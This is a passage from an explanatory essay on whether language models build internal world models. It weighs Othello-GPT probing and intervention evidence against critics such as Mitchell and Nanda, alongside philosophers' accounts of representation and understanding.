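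Mitchell and Li reach different conclusions, but both accept that Othello-GPT represents the board internally and uses that representation. Mitchell's definition of a world model also requires it to be abstract and easy to use, and she thinks a "bag of heuristics" is neither. She compares such heuristics to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' motions through many separate corrections. In February 2025, she concluded that strong evidence for abstract world models in language models was still missing.

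Mitchell predicts that a model made of such rules could not easily adapt to a 10×10 board. Othello-GPT has no tokens for the additional squares, so even a perfect understanding of the rules would not let it play there without more training. Researchers could test her prediction fairly by adding the tokens and counting how many games the model needs to learn the larger board, compared with an untrained copy. If it needed almost as many, that would support her claim.

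Marcus later broadened the charge in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, which opens with an AI-generated video of a chess player reaching across the table and sliding the opponent's pawn sideways. This is a failure of transitions, the third sense, in a video generator, so it has no direct bearing on whether a network trained on chess moves contains a readable board.

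The dispute about decoding has also spread from places to emotions and pain. In 2026, one study decoded characters' emotions from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and another decoded descriptions of pain from those of 25 open-weight models. *World Properties without World Models* repeats the pain analysis with static word vectors and the emotion analysis on similar stories. The vectors ranked a random pain sentence above a random control 85% to 88% of the time (chance is 50%). They did about as well at telling twelve emotions apart in stories that never named the emotion. Both original studies also report effects on behaviour, which Barenholtz leaves out of the comparison. The baseline therefore weakens decoding as evidence that the models represent these states, but it doesn't address evidence that the models use them.

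### What philosophers made of Othello

Since 2025, several philosophers have used Othello-GPT as a positive example. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz distinguish understanding a concept, understanding the state of the world and understanding a principle. They credit Othello-GPT with a dynamic understanding of the state of the world because it updates its board as the game proceeds. Their example of understanding a principle is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 by a general method equivalent to rotating around a circle. On their account, one can accept the decoded board as evidence that Othello-GPT understands the state of the game without claiming that it has grasped Othello's rules as a single principle.

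Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who compares the Othello board to a jet stream in a climate model. A trained observer can find the jet stream in the simulation, although no variable stands for it, and nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a linear probe can read the board, so the network has organised the information in an accessible way. This reply seems too weak. The strength of a jet stream over a region is roughly a weighted sum of simulated wind speeds, so a linear probe could probably find that too.

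Beckmann and Queloz's second argument is that the probe's directions mirror the layout of the board. They repeated the PCA with Nanda and colleagues' linear probes and got a clearer grid than the original analysis did. But probes on an untrained network also give a grid, though a jumbled one, and Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that they have not shown that the model uses the layout.

The edits are the most important evidence, because they test conditions that other philosophers have set for calling something a representation. Yetman (2025) and Williams (2026) require that an internal state help cause the relevant behaviour, and that the system's use of that state explain its success. Mollo and Millière (2025) address a further requirement, that a representation must be able to be wrong. They argue that training selects internal states for what they do, which gives those states a function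 and therefore a way to fail. By these standards, the board in the full-sized Othello-GPT is a good candidate. If the board is wrong about D5 and the model then predicts an illegal move, the error in the board explains the illegal move. The board in Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer models is not a good candidate, because editing it does not change the predicted moves, and the map in Llama-2 has not been shown to meet these standards.

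Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a stricter view, named after the philosopher Jerry Fodor. On this view, a model would represent mathematical information only if it had a series of representations that transform in law-like ways, matching ordinary patterns of reasoning. For Othello, the flipping process would then matter as much as the finished board, and researchers found the local rules in that process.

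Beckmann and Queloz also claim that Othello-GPT grasps the position as a connected system, because distant squares affect its choice of move. This is their least convincing use of the evidence, because the distant effects appeared in the model trained on championship games, where some may reflect imprecise edits.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses a deliberately undemanding definition of understanding. Under this definition, a system understands a property if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably connected to its target, and produces reliable predictions. For Othello, the connection includes the convention that each token names a square. Freeborn distinguishes between evidence that the board can be decoded and evidence that Othello-GPT uses it, and concludes that the system understands both the game and the position.

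Local rules are compatible with this verdict because Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree. Networks often have "fractured understanding", made of pieces that work locally but barely support each other. Freeborn counts even the mine/theirs labels as a mild example, since the network's variables differ from the ones people first looked for. Mitchell and Freeborn could therefore agree on what every neuron in Othello-GPT does and still disagree about whether it has a model of the game.

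### From one game to a general language model

The case for extending the Othello result to language models starts from what they share with the Othello model. Both are transformers that learn by predicting the next token, without direct access to whatever produced the sequence. The OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, whom Mitchell quotes, calls text "a projection of the world" and says that a network learns more and more aspects of that world by predicting the text. Othello is a controlled version of this idea. Learning from language should be easier in one respect, since books often state facts outright, while a list of Othello moves doesn't record which discs have flipped.

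Nanda gives the most detailed reasons for caution, despite thinking it obvious that language models learn more than statistical correlations. Othello has one compact state that is enough to predict legal moves, so computing it helps a network a great deal. Nanda estimates that the board takes up about 128 of Othello-GPT's 512 dimensions, two for each square. A language model must divide its capacity among many subjects, and a shortcut that uses less of it will often work nearly as well. Nanda expects world models to form only where they noticeably improve prediction and the network is large enough to hold them.

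One of Nanda's examples was chess, where pieces never change colour, so a chatbot might find a piece by looking up its last move instead of keeping a board. Karvonen later decoded accurate boards from chess models, but those models were trained only on chess. The result doesn't show how a chatbot handles chess, which is a small share of its training text.

Nanda also argues that mistakes are weak evidence against a world model in a large system, because the world model would be one mechanism among many and a prompt can easily trigger another. This is plausible, but it means that neither good nor bad answers can show whether the system has a world model. To find out, researchers have to find the mechanism and intervene on it.

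For general language models, they have done this more convincingly with concepts than with states. Beckmann and Queloz cite a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. This shows that a concept affects what the model says, but the model did not have to track a changing situation. Tehenan and colleagues claim to have found a "basic spatial world model" in a Llama model, but say that they did not investigate change over time or whether objects persist. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports that language models distinguish commonplace, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events. This is useful evidence about general models, although it requires much less of them than predicting what happens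 next.

Freeborn does not extend the conclusion about Othello-GPT to language models without further argument. Othello-GPT's tokens stand for squares by a fixed convention, whereas the connection between words and things is disputed. Freeborn would first ask whether a language model understands language, and then whether that gives it any understanding of the world. The October 2026 textbook by van Duijn and colleagues has a separate heading for the question as it applies to agents, which are systems that act and observe the results. An agent can compare what it expected with what happened, which neither Othello-GPT nor Llama-2 could do in the experiments that produced the board positions and maps.
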